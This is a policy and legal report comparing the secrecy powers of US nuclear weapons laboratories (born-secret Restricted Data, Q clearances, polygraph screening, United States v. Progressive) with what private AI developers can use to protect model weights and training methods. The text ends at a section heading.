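# The legal powers behind secrecy at US nuclear weapons laboratories, and which of them a private AI developer can obtain

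## Background: what the laboratories and the AI developers protect, and with what powers

The United States protects the designs of its nuclear weapons with legal powers that no private company holds. Three laboratories design the weapons: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. Federal law makes information about weapons design secret, and federal officials decide who may see it. The government owns the sites and the computers, its counterintelligence officers look for foreign spies, and it can prosecute anyone who gives the secrets away.

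Companies that develop advanced AI, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also have something foreign states would like to steal, the weights of their models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. The companies protect them with the means open to any private owner: confidentiality agreements with staff, property rights in buildings and machines, and trade-secret law, which protects commercially valuable information as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Which of the laboratories' powers a company could add to these, and who would have to grant them, depends on where each power comes from.

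### The laboratories and their overseers

The United States ended underground nuclear test explosions in 1992. Since then the laboratories have relied heavily on computer simulation to judge whether the weapons in the stockpile are safe and would work, and they have bought some of the largest computers in the world to run it. On November 18, 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency in charge of the weapons, announced that El Capitan, a computer at Livermore, had reached 1.742 quintillion calculations a second, a world record according to NNSA (2024). All three laboratories share it, and Livermore has since moved it to classified operations, according to AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications. Los Alamos National Laboratory expects its next weapons computer, Mission, to start work in 2027 and to run "exclusively in the classified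 space".

These machines increasingly run AI as well as physics. A project newsletter from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes Mission as a single platform for weapon simulations and the largest current AI models. Sandia leads an effort to train one AI model across the three sites, and an NNSA program director told Sandia Lab News (2025) that the agency will need a lasting ability to train models on its classified data. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that it moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network in 2025 and then began running OpenAI's o3 model on it. A model that OpenAI protects as a trade secret therefore runs on a machine covered by federal secrecy rules.

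The NNSA is a separately organized agency inside the Department of Energy. The *National Nuclear Security Administration Act*, as amended and published by the department (2024), makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for policy on security and counterintelligence. It puts the NNSA's Administrator, who answers to the Secretary, in charge of security, counterintelligence and cybersecurity within the agency, and of the contracts under which the laboratories operate. A company, Triad National Security, runs Los Alamos for the NNSA under one of these contracts, using a site and equipment that the government owns. Most people who work there are Triad employees, not civil servants. Each year the laboratory's director must certify in writing whether the laboratory complies fully with the department's security requirements and, if it does not, give a schedule for complying.

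### Who has held the powers since 1939

Nuclear secrecy in the United States began as a private arrangement among scientists. Quist recounts in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* how the physicist Leo Szilard and others tried from February 1939 to persuade colleagues to withhold papers on nuclear fission. The first attempt failed because letters to the leading French group led to misunderstandings and some American scientists saw no need for secrecy. By June 1940 a committee of scientists was reviewing papers before publication, without government urging. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists, whose own measurements of graphite were wrong, turned to heavy water instead and never got enough of it. Voluntary secrecy could therefore work, but it covered only people who agreed to it.

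The Army took over in 1942 and set up the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war, by the Department of Energy's count. The project's controls covered soldiers, officials and, for the first time, many employees of private corporations and universities.

After the war, Congress wrote this secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the bomb program to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, created the category of Restricted Data, and required a security clearance for access to it. Quist writes that members of Congress doubted the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough to protect atomic secrets, and that news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada increased their doubts. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on the use of atomic energy and allowed a commercial nuclear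 power industry to develop under the Commission's regulation.

The agency in charge of the weapons program has changed three times since. On October 11, 1974, President Ford signed a law abolishing the Atomic Energy Commission. According to the Department of Energy, two successors opened on January 19, 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the weapons program. The Department of Energy absorbed the weapons program on October 1, 1977. Congress created the NNSA through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000, and the NNSA dates its founding to 2000. The Atomic Energy Act has remained the legal basis for the secrecy throughout.

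### Classification, clearance and need-to-know

Classifying information makes it an official secret and sets how strictly its holders must guard it. The grades in use today are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A clearance is the government's finding that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain grade. Investigators look at the person's criminal record and finances, and they may interview friends and relatives or ask for a polygraph test. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025) point out in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that the investigation can take months and sometimes years.

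A clearance alone does not give its holder access to classified files. The holder must also have a need-to-know, meaning a reason that comes from the job. The Manhattan Project's rules allowed a person to have information only if the work required it, and only as much as the work required. Under such rules, a cleared chemist who purifies uranium is not entitled to read about detonators. One drawback is that people who could help each other may never learn of each other's problems. Quist notes that the policy significantly delayed the bomb project at least once, and that it allegedly came close to causing a nuclear accident at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

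For a private company, the classification level of a secret matters less than the legal basis for its secrecy. Restricted Data is secret by statute from the moment it exists, even if a private person creates it, whereas national security information becomes secret only when an official acting under an executive order decides that it should be.

### Model weights and Security Level 5

An AI model's weights are the very large number of internal values that training adjusts until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense, along with the developer's monitoring and usage limits. To run the model, the thief needs some computing power, which RAND estimated would cost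 under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

States have a further motive for theft if models begin to do AI research themselves, because a stolen model would then help the thief build the next one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats a company close to that point as a main case for the strictest protection. The draft standard comes from a nonprofit task force whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI.

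RAND's scale for such protection has five levels, each matched to a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attacks that a system at this level should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professional hackers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

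Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker at Security Level 5 as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with skills years ahead of anything publicly known and access that a state has built up over decades. Under RAND's benchmark for this level, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where the company needs them to serve customers. Nobody may enter the room unsupervised, and even people with approved access cannot take large amounts of data out. Hardware and software must come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. Eight independent layers of defense protect the weights. Overall, the protection must match what the government requires for Top Secret intelligence in its most tightly restricted compartments.

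RAND concluded in 2024 that Security Level 5 was "currently not possible" and that fully reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. RAND based this judgment on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed closely about the lower levels but far less about Level 5. Some thought the measures for Level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

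Nevo, the study's lead author, later went further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, arguing that nobody is likely to build a data center of this kind without government support. Companies bear only part of the harm that a theft would cause, and a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't will fall behind them. Nevo proposes a set of data centers, costing tens of billions of dollars, that the government would own and run in partnership with companies, much as it does with the Department of Energy's laboratories.

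RAND has since revised part of its view. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that builders can construct a Level 5 facility today with proven technology, provided that it only runs models that are already trained. The facility would be severely limited, with little connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The report recommends such sites for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general commercial use. The design consists of engineering measures, such as strict partitions between systems and cables that carry data in one direction only. It shows that a company could get the building, but the people who work there are a separate problem.

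The task force's draft adopts large parts of the intelligence agencies' building code for secure rooms, but it replaces the official who would approve the room with the company's own security chief, and the government clearance with a private vetting scheme. Thiergart and colleagues call this scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances. They leave open whether it is enough, and say companies may need classified contracts, information from the government, or new legal authority.

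Know-how is harder to guard than weights. A file of several terabytes is difficult to steal unnoticed, and the strictest rules need to apply only to the small groups who work on it directly, as Nevo told Tschirhart and Stockton. But a researcher can reveal a better training method in a conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to such methods and finds that the top two may require vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company might not be able to carry out some of these measures without government involvement. In this respect a training method is more like a bomb design than the weights are, so the laboratories' powers over what people know and say matter more for protecting it.

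A company cannot provide some kinds of protection itself, however well it vets its staff and builds its defenses. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most, and a national policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first. Several of the authors disclose an interest, since they work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, but that company could not sell a deterrence policy.

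### Five ways to obtain a power

A company has five possible ways to get one of the laboratories' powers. The first needs no official's permission, and the last takes the asset out of private ownership. This report classifies each power under the earliest way in this order that provides it.

1. **Contract and property rights.** A company can lock its server room and have every engineer sign a confidentiality agreement.
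2. **A government sponsor.** A company that wants to keep a single Secret document on its premises needs a facility clearance, the government's finding that it may hold classified information. It cannot simply apply for one: a government body or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it.
3. **Executive action.** The president and the agencies can use authority they already have. An executive order of June 2, 2026 singles out AI models by their hacking ability, as measured on a classified benchmark, according to the trade magazine R&D World (2026). A company can keep its own tests confidential, but it cannot classify them.
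4. **A new statute.** Only Congress can lengthen the maximum prison sentence that federal law sets for stealing a trade secret.
5. **Government ownership.** The NNSA can replace the contractor that runs Los Alamos, and the buildings, the computers and the files stay where they are, because they belong to the government.

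## Restricted Data: information that is secret by law from the moment it exists

Most government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them. In the Atomic Energy Act, Congress instead defined a class of information about nuclear weapons, made all of it secret, and left officials to decide what to release. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Quist describes the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to have set up a program for restricting the spread of information.

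### What the definition covers

Restricted Data, as the U.S. Code's *Development and Control of Atomic Energy* (2010) defines it, means all data concerning any of three subjects:

1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
2. the production of special nuclear material, which is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. the use of that material to produce energy.

Data stop being Restricted Data only when officials declassify them or remove them from the category. The definition is very broad. Read literally, its third subject covers the workings of every commercial nuclear power station, and "design" includes the research behind a drawing as well as the drawing itself.

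The definition does not mention who produced or owns the data, and it does not require any official to have seen them. Suppose a physicist working alone, who has no government contract and has never seen a classified document, finds a simpler way to build a warhead. On a literal reading, the physicist's notes are Restricted Data as soon as they exist.

The Department of Energy decides what falls within the definition. The preamble to its 2018 rule, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, describes this authority as government-wide, so the Pentagon cannot decide on its own that a new fact is Restricted Data. Under the current text of the rule, Part 1045 of the department's regulations (eCFR, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*), new information that fits the definition provisionally counts as Restricted Data until the director of the department's Office of Classification rules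 on it.

The director may not classify information to hide a crime, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The director weighs how widely known the information is, whether it would help another country or terrorists build a weapon, and how its publication would benefit the public. The information stays secret only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". If significant doubt remains, the director may not classify it.

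The rule also gives the director a starting presumption for many subjects. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives, even retired ones, are presumed secret. Basic science, including mathematics and physics, is presumed open, and so is most civilian reactor technology. In practice, therefore, much less information is secret under the statute's third subject than its wording suggests.

Only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify information that people in the United States generated without a government contract. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register without revealing any details.

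This procedure fits awkwardly with the idea that the information was secret all along. The statutory definition does not require a letter from the Secretary, yet under the department's own rule, the letter is what classifies private work. Before the letter arrives, the department has not classified the physicist's notes, but anyone who publishes them may still be breaking the Act.

The regulation is also less permanent than the statute. In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued a rule, *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), that would have made Part 1045 expire after five years unless the Secretary renewed it. The department withdrew the rule on July 9 after critical comments, but an identical proposal was still pending then, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If Part 1045 lapsed, the definition in the Act would remain in force, but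 private inventors would lose the rule that reserves their cases for the Secretary, and the "significant doubt" test would also end.

### How information leaves the category, and who may receive it

Section 142 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the Energy Department to determine from time to time which Restricted Data it can publish without undue risk, and to declassify them. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Defense Department has to agree, and the president settles any dispute between the two. Restricted Data never have a date on which their secrecy expires, although other government secrets can.

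Under the rule in the eCFR, an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify information, although officials will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is credible enough. People with access must not comment on the accuracy of press reports, because a comment could confirm a correct guess.

Some information moves to a second category, Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. The two departments move information there when they agree that it relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons and that the ordinary safeguards for defense secrets will protect it adequately. The armed forces can then handle facts such as the locations of particular weapons without applying all the rules for bomb designs. The Act's limits on sharing with foreign governments still apply.

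The departments also moved some design information this way, and for decades they could not move it back. *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, reports a 2010 statement by Andrew Weston-Dawkes of the Office of Classification that Formerly Restricted Data by then included "some of the most sensitive design information", such as how weapons are armed and how their controls prevent unauthorized use. Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress in 2011 for the power to return such information to the Restricted Data category, and Congress granted it in January 2013. The departments must agree that the original reason for the move has weakened and that restoring the information serves national security.

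Access to Restricted Data depends on a clearance and on the needs of the job. For military personnel and defense contractors, the head of the relevant defense agency must certify that their duties require the data and determine that access will not endanger security. Foreign governments can receive Restricted Data only under the Act's provisions for international cooperation. If the purpose is to help another country improve its nuclear weapons, that country must already have made substantial progress in developing them. A company that holds Restricted Data cannot license it to whomever it likes, as it could a trade secret, even if its own staff discovered the data.

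### Why an executive order cannot do the same

The government classifies its other secrets under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. The order covers far more subjects than the Atomic Energy Act, including military plans, intelligence sources and scientific matters that bear on national security. But it applies only to government information, which the eCFR defines as information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it.

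| | Restricted Data | National security information |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act | Executive Order 13526 |
| Subjects | Nuclear weapons, nuclear material and nuclear energy | Any of the national security subjects listed in the order |
| Whose information | Anyone's | The government's, including work that others do for it |
| How it becomes secret | It fits the statutory definition | An official decides that it needs protection |
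| Automatic declassification | Never | Possible on a set date or event |
| Final appeal within the government | Department of Energy | An interagency panel |

The third row matters most for an AI developer. If the company trains a model for the NNSA under contract, officials can classify the result because it was produced for the government. If the company trains a model with its own money and for its own customers, the order gives officials no such power, however dangerous they think the model is. The company has no authority to classify the model itself, even if it wants to. It could sell the model to the government or develop it under a government contract, but the information would then be the government's.

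A president could rewrite the order, as several presidents have rewritten its predecessors, but an executive order only instructs the executive branch. To make a company's independent research secret, a president would need legal authority over private information. For nuclear information, the Atomic Energy Act provides that authority.

### United States v. Progressive

The most direct test of that power came in 1979, when the government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article explaining the hydrogen bomb. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts that Howard Morland, a writer without a clearance, had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees. He used their answers and public material to write the article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It."

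The government was asking for a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech in advance, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, the magazine argued that Morland had only collected what any diligent person could find. The government conceded that some of the information was public but argued that the danger came from presenting certain concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", which meant that public facts could become secret once somebody had put them together in the right way.

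Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos during the war, supported the government in an affidavit. He stated that the public literature did not reveal the manuscript's design concepts, and he did not believe that scientists outside the government weapons programs knew them. Judge Warren accepted this. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in asking the right questions and telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones, which meant that the article conveyed more than its sources combined.

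Warren thought the article might save a medium-sized country some years of failed attempts at a hydrogen bomb. He did not think it would let someone build one in a basement, because a bomb also requires a large industry and many skilled scientists. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but that a later court or legislature could repair the damage, whereas wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". On March 26, 1979, he issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until a full trial. To his knowledge, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

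The magazine had relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren saw several differences. The Pentagon Papers described events at least three years old, and the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment. Warren thought the most important difference was that Congress had passed a statute for nuclear information, the Atomic Energy Act. The Act forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data if they have reason to think it will be used to harm the country or give a foreign nation an advantage. It also lets the government ask a court to stop a violation before it happens.

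The magazine's lawyers then found that the government itself had released the secret. Officials had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports, which had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the bomb. In June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin nevertheless refused to lift the injunction. Warren held that an official mistake did not put the reports in the public domain, and could not tell from the evidence whether any foreign scientist or agent had read them. He also discounted newspaper articles that hinted at the same concepts, because they were vague and speculative while Morland's account was accurate and detailed.

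Warren added that an injunction would have been justified even without the Act, because publication was likely to cause direct, immediate and irreparable injury to the country. This weakens the claim that the statute decided the case. Still, because of the Act, the government did not have to persuade a judge that courts have an unwritten power to suppress technical information.

No higher court reviewed any of this. The government gave up after other people published the information. The Seventh Circuit's entry in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated October 1, reads only "dismissed". The article appeared in November. The Progressive later wrote that the government had moved to end the injunction because it expected to lose, which is plausible but comes from the winning side. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, regards Warren's opinion as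 a continuing precedent for decisions about classification. Other judges may find it persuasive, but they do not have to follow one district judge's preliminary ruling.

### Private inventions that the government has classified

Morland had rediscovered something the government already knew and had classified. A company that invents something new is a different case, and the government has rarely used the Act against such inventions.

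The clearest example is SILEX, a process that uses lasers to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs need. The Federation of American Scientists corrected its initial report that the classification of SILEX was "the first and only time" the government had used this authority on privately generated information. Weston-Dawkes, by then director of the Office of Classification, recalled at least one other case, involving a technology similar to AVLIS, which uses lasers to separate isotopes in a vapor of uranium atoms. Bryan Siebert, a former director, remembered an earlier case from the early 1970s, when a private company, KMS Fusion, was trying to produce fusion energy with lasers and the government considered some of its technology classified.

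Two of the three examples depend on officials' memories, and Weston-Dawkes was speaking offhand, so there may be others. The correction also describes more routine contact between the government and private researchers. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice instructing "any person" who had demonstrated a new way to separate isotopes to tell the Commission, which would then advise on classification. Weston-Dawkes said officials had long approached private researchers whose work might need review. A company in a sensitive field may therefore hear from the department well before the Secretary signs anything.

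All three known cases involved nuclear technology in the narrow sense. Two were methods of separating isotopes, a necessary step in making bomb material from uranium. The third was a method of producing fusion, a reaction that hydrogen bombs also use. The government did not extend the category in any of these cases to a general-purpose technology that might also help a weapons designer, such as a faster computer.

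### Objections to the doctrine

Critics of this system object first that it keeps too much secret. The Federation of American Scientists argues that Congress should abolish the Formerly Restricted Data category and move its contents into the ordinary classification system. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory board, made the narrower proposal that agencies review such records like any others once they are 25 years old. Both proposals concern old military records that the government now handles under special rules because of their subject, and neither would release bomb designs.

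Vagueness is a more serious problem for private researchers. "All data concerning" the design of weapons has no obvious limit, and the detailed guides that list which facts are secret do not help an outsider, because the rule in the eCFR limits even the unclassified guides to people with a need to know. Warren held that the Act was not vague as applied to Morland. His case was easy in one respect, because a detailed account of how a hydrogen bomb works fits any reading of the definition. A laser physicist or a company with a new isotope process has more reason to call the Act vague.

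The constitutional objection is that a law can't make a person's own thoughts secret and then punish their publication. The government has an interest in controlling its own files, and it can hold employees to their promises, but Morland had made no promise and taken no files. The magazine also argued that citizens needed the information to judge nuclear policy. Warren saw no reason why they needed the technical details. I think Warren had a point about a bomb design, but it doesn't address the objection about people who made the government no promise and took nothing from it.

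The government argues that delay has value even when a secret will not last. Warren noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, although the magazine called the information easy to find. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Warren recognized, the cost of the industry needed to build the bomb also keeps countries from getting it. The graphite measurements that American physicists withheld in 1940 are a better example, since German scientists later chose the wrong material. An expert whose affidavit appears in *The United States vs. The Progressive* argued that such secrecy fails and also obstructs research. Both can be true, since secrecy can slow a rival for a few years while also slowing everyone else.

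### Whether the Act already covers AI models

An AI model can do what Morland did, and much faster. It learns from a very large number of public documents and can combine facts that no single author has put together. Zhang and Henderson of Princeton University argue that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it drew only on public sources. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine its model's answers.

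The department's regulation supports part of this argument. It allows officials to classify a combination of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something secret, and a large collection of unclassified items if the selection or completeness adds enough value. But Judge Warren restrained an accurate, detailed and comprehensive account and disregarded vague ones, so the precedent is a poor match for a chatbot that repeats an encyclopedia's description of a bomb or invents a design that would not work. Zhang and Henderson see "a high chance" of liability for answers synthesized from public sources. That seems too confident, given that the main authority is one preliminary ruling. They also do not discuss the rule that only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify private work.

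They are more tentative about weights. If a model's weights contain nuclear secrets that the public can extract, they suggest, the model itself might be born secret, or perhaps only the weights that hold the nuclear information. They treat a model that a company runs on its own computers differently, because the company can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can't reliably filter the answers, and can't take the file back.

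Even if all of this is right, the Act would cover a model only because of its nuclear content. The weights of a model that writes software or proves theorems are not data concerning atomic weapons, nuclear material or nuclear energy, however valuable or dangerous they are. Neither is a training method that improves every model, which is much closer to mathematics, a field the regulation presumes to be open. If a developer removed the nuclear information from a model so thoroughly that nobody could recover or reconstruct it, the argument for treating the model as Restricted Data would no longer apply, even though the model would be just as useful to a thief.

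If the weapons laboratories train a copy of a developer's model on their own classified designs, its weights could well contain Restricted Data. Because the work is the government's, officials could classify the copy without relying on the born-secret doctrine. That would protect the laboratories' copy, but the developer's original, on its commercial servers, would remain a trade secret.

Coverage would do a developer little good anyway. If its main model became Restricted Data, the company could no longer offer the model to the public or let uncleared engineers work on the weights, and it would need government permission to hold the weights itself. Zhang and Henderson add that a company's own warnings could count against it. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it was substantially closer to seeing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from advanced models. A prosecutor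 could cite such a statement as evidence that the company had reason to believe its model's answers would cause harm. This gives companies a reason to say less about the dangers they find, unless the government tells them in advance how to test for nuclear secrets and what to do with the results. Zhang and Henderson recommend that the government do so, but they doubt that restricting information is the right tool once ordinary people can use models that reconstruct the secrets.

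### What a company has instead

A developer therefore has to rely on private law to protect its weights and training methods. A confidentiality agreement can cover any subject the company chooses, including ones that no official would think of classifying. But it binds only the people who sign it. The company can sue an engineer who signs and then takes a training method to a competitor, but it has no claim under the agreement against a stranger who works out the same method.

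Trade-secret law goes further than contract because it also applies to thieves and to people who acquire a secret knowing it was stolen. But it protects the owner against improper means of getting the information, which the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 expressly defines to exclude independent derivation and reverse engineering. Researchers at another company who discover the same training method through their own experiments may use, sell or publish it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, someone who discovers a bomb design independently does not thereby gain a right to publish it.

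The two systems also treat a lost secret differently. The court considered the reports on the open shelves at Los Alamos still classified, and officials took them back. A trade secret loses its legal protection once it is generally known. The company may be able to claim damages from whoever leaked it, but it cannot make the rest of the industry stop using it. The company's position is slightly better for weights than for know-how, which a rival could discover independently at any time. A rival is very unlikely to arrive at the same weights by chance, so a copy is good evidence of theft.

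The power to make information secret no matter who creates it is at step four of the five-step scale because it requires a new statute. Contracts, at step one, bind only those who sign them. A government sponsor or an executive order can add classification only for work that belongs to the government or that the company does for it. Congress would have to write a definition for AI, as it did for nuclear energy in 1946. The dismissal of the *Progressive* case left open whether the Constitution would allow that.

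## Q clearances, and what a private employer may ask of its staff

Thousands of people have to work with bomb designs that the law keeps secret. The government decides whom to trust with them, and it can check police and intelligence files first. An AI developer has to decide which of its staff can access its model weights, but it can't see those files. Employment law also limits what it may ask staff and what it may do with their answers.

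### From job offer to clearance

Under 42 U.S.C. 2165, a section of the Atomic Energy Act printed in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, each contractor must agree in writing to keep people away from Restricted Data until the government has cleared them. Federal investigators must have reported on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the Department of Energy must have found that the access will not endanger national security. Triad, the company that runs Los Alamos, therefore hires its own physicists but cannot decide which of them see weapon designs. The U.S. Code's *Background investigations of certain personnel at Department of Energy facilities* requires the same investigation for anyone at a weapons laboratory who works in or around a place where Restricted Data is present, which can include an electrician who never opens a classified file.

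The Department of Energy issues two clearances, which it calls access authorizations. The lower one, L, covers less sensitive material. The higher one, Q, covers Secret and Top Secret Restricted Data and requires as deep an investigation as an ordinary Top Secret clearance. By the department's count, 92,177 people held a Q clearance in April 2021.

An employer has to request a Q clearance for someone whose job requires the access; people cannot apply on their own. At NNSA sites, the contractor first reviews the candidate's background, unless the person already has a current clearance from another agency. The candidate then fills in Standard Form 86, which asks about homes and jobs over the past ten years, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Candidates must also submit fingerprints and pass a drug test within 60 days of signing the form, according to the Department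 of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Security*.

Federal investigators check a candidate's answers. They obtain court, credit and police records, interview the candidate, and talk to former employers and neighbors. They also search FBI and intelligence files for the candidate's name. If they find evidence of doubtful loyalty, the Atomic Energy Act requires the FBI to investigate fully. Candidates may refuse to answer a question, but *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2016), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the department stop processing the application if they do. Deliberately giving a false answer is a federal crime.

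Officials judge the findings by SEAD 4, the national guidelines that the Director of National Intelligence issued in December 2016. The guidelines list 13 areas of concern, including foreign influence, debt, drug use and misuse of computers. Officials consider how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, and whether somebody could use it for blackmail. The result is, in the regulation's words, "a comprehensive, common-sense judgment". Officials must grant the clearance if they find nothing adverse and refuse it if any doubt remains.

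The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated searches of records alert security staff soon after an event such as an arrest. The main investigating agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The number of alerts waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

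### Suspension, hearing and appeal

When adverse information arrives about someone who has a clearance, a local security official tries to resolve it, usually by talking to the person. If that fails, or if the threat looks immediate, the official can recommend suspension, and a senior manager has two working days to decide. If the manager suspends the clearance, the department tells the employer at once, and the person loses access to classified work before any hearing.

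Part 710 of the department's regulations sets out the next steps for both new applicants and people under suspension. The person receives a letter explaining the department's doubts in as much detail as secrecy permits, and has 20 days to request a hearing. An administrative judge, a department lawyer with a Q clearance, hears the case. The person can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine most opposing witnesses.

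But the judge may also consider a statement from a confidential informant whom the person can't question, or a classified record that the person can't read. The department provides a summary if it can, and the judge must allow for the person's disadvantage. The judge may not consider how much the department's program would suffer without the employee, so a laboratory cannot save a clearance by arguing that a scientist is irreplaceable. A private company would probably give that argument a lot of weight.

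Either side can appeal to a panel of three headquarters officials, only one of whom may come from the security field. The panel's decision is final. Someone who loses can ask for reconsideration after a year, but needs a job offer that requires a clearance and either new evidence or convincing proof of reform. An employee who suspects retaliation for whistleblowing can complain to the department's inspector general, but the clearance case continues in the meantime.

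### Why courts rarely overturn a refusal

Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a Navy submarine base in Washington State. The Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and a gun offense, two earlier gun convictions that he had left off his application, and past drinking problems. His job required a clearance, so he lost it. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures but could not decide whether Egan deserved a clearance.

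Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, reasoned that granting a clearance means predicting what a person will do, possibly under pressure from a foreign government, and that an outside board has no good way to decide how much risk an agency should accept. He also traced control over access to secrets to the president's role as commander in chief, and wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". The three dissenters replied that Congress had given dismissed employees a hearing on the reasons for their dismissal, which meant little if the board had to accept the main reason without examining it.

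The decision concerned an administrative board, but lower courts have since applied its reasoning to most lawsuits over clearances, including many that allege discrimination. Congress could still provide for review on the merits, and courts will still enforce an agency's own procedures. In *Webster v. Doe*, also from 1988, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims even though the law left the dismissal to the agency's director. For most people who lose a Q clearance, though, the department's appeal panel is the last body that will consider whether they should have lost it.

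### Polygraphs and the Human Reliability Program

Some posts require a counterintelligence evaluation as well as a Q clearance. Under Part 709 of its regulations, the Department of Energy evaluates people in intelligence work, in certain highly restricted programs, and in posts with routine access to Top Secret Restricted Data. The evaluation may include a polygraph test. The department can also require a test of anyone with access to its secrets after an incident with a foreign connection, and someone who refuses may lose the clearance. An unfavorable test result alone can't justify dismissal, but the department may suspend access while it investigates.

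The evidence for polygraph screening is weak. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 National Research Council review commissioned by the department, uses a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumes a test more accurate than the evidence supported for screening. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent employees would also fail. Setting it to fail only about 40 innocent employees would let eight spies pass. Screening may still deter some people, and others confess before or during the test. The department narrowed its polygraph rule in 2006.

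The Human Reliability Program, under Part 712, applies mostly to people who could directly cause a disaster, such as those who assemble nuclear explosives or guard large quantities of plutonium. They need a Q clearance and a yearly medical assessment, supervisor review and security review. They also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. A supervisor who notices worrying behavior can remove them from their duties immediately. The program exists partly to catch problems that a clearance investigation could miss, such as a loyal employee's mental health crisis. An AI developer might want something similar for the few employees who can copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards.

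### How long a clearance takes

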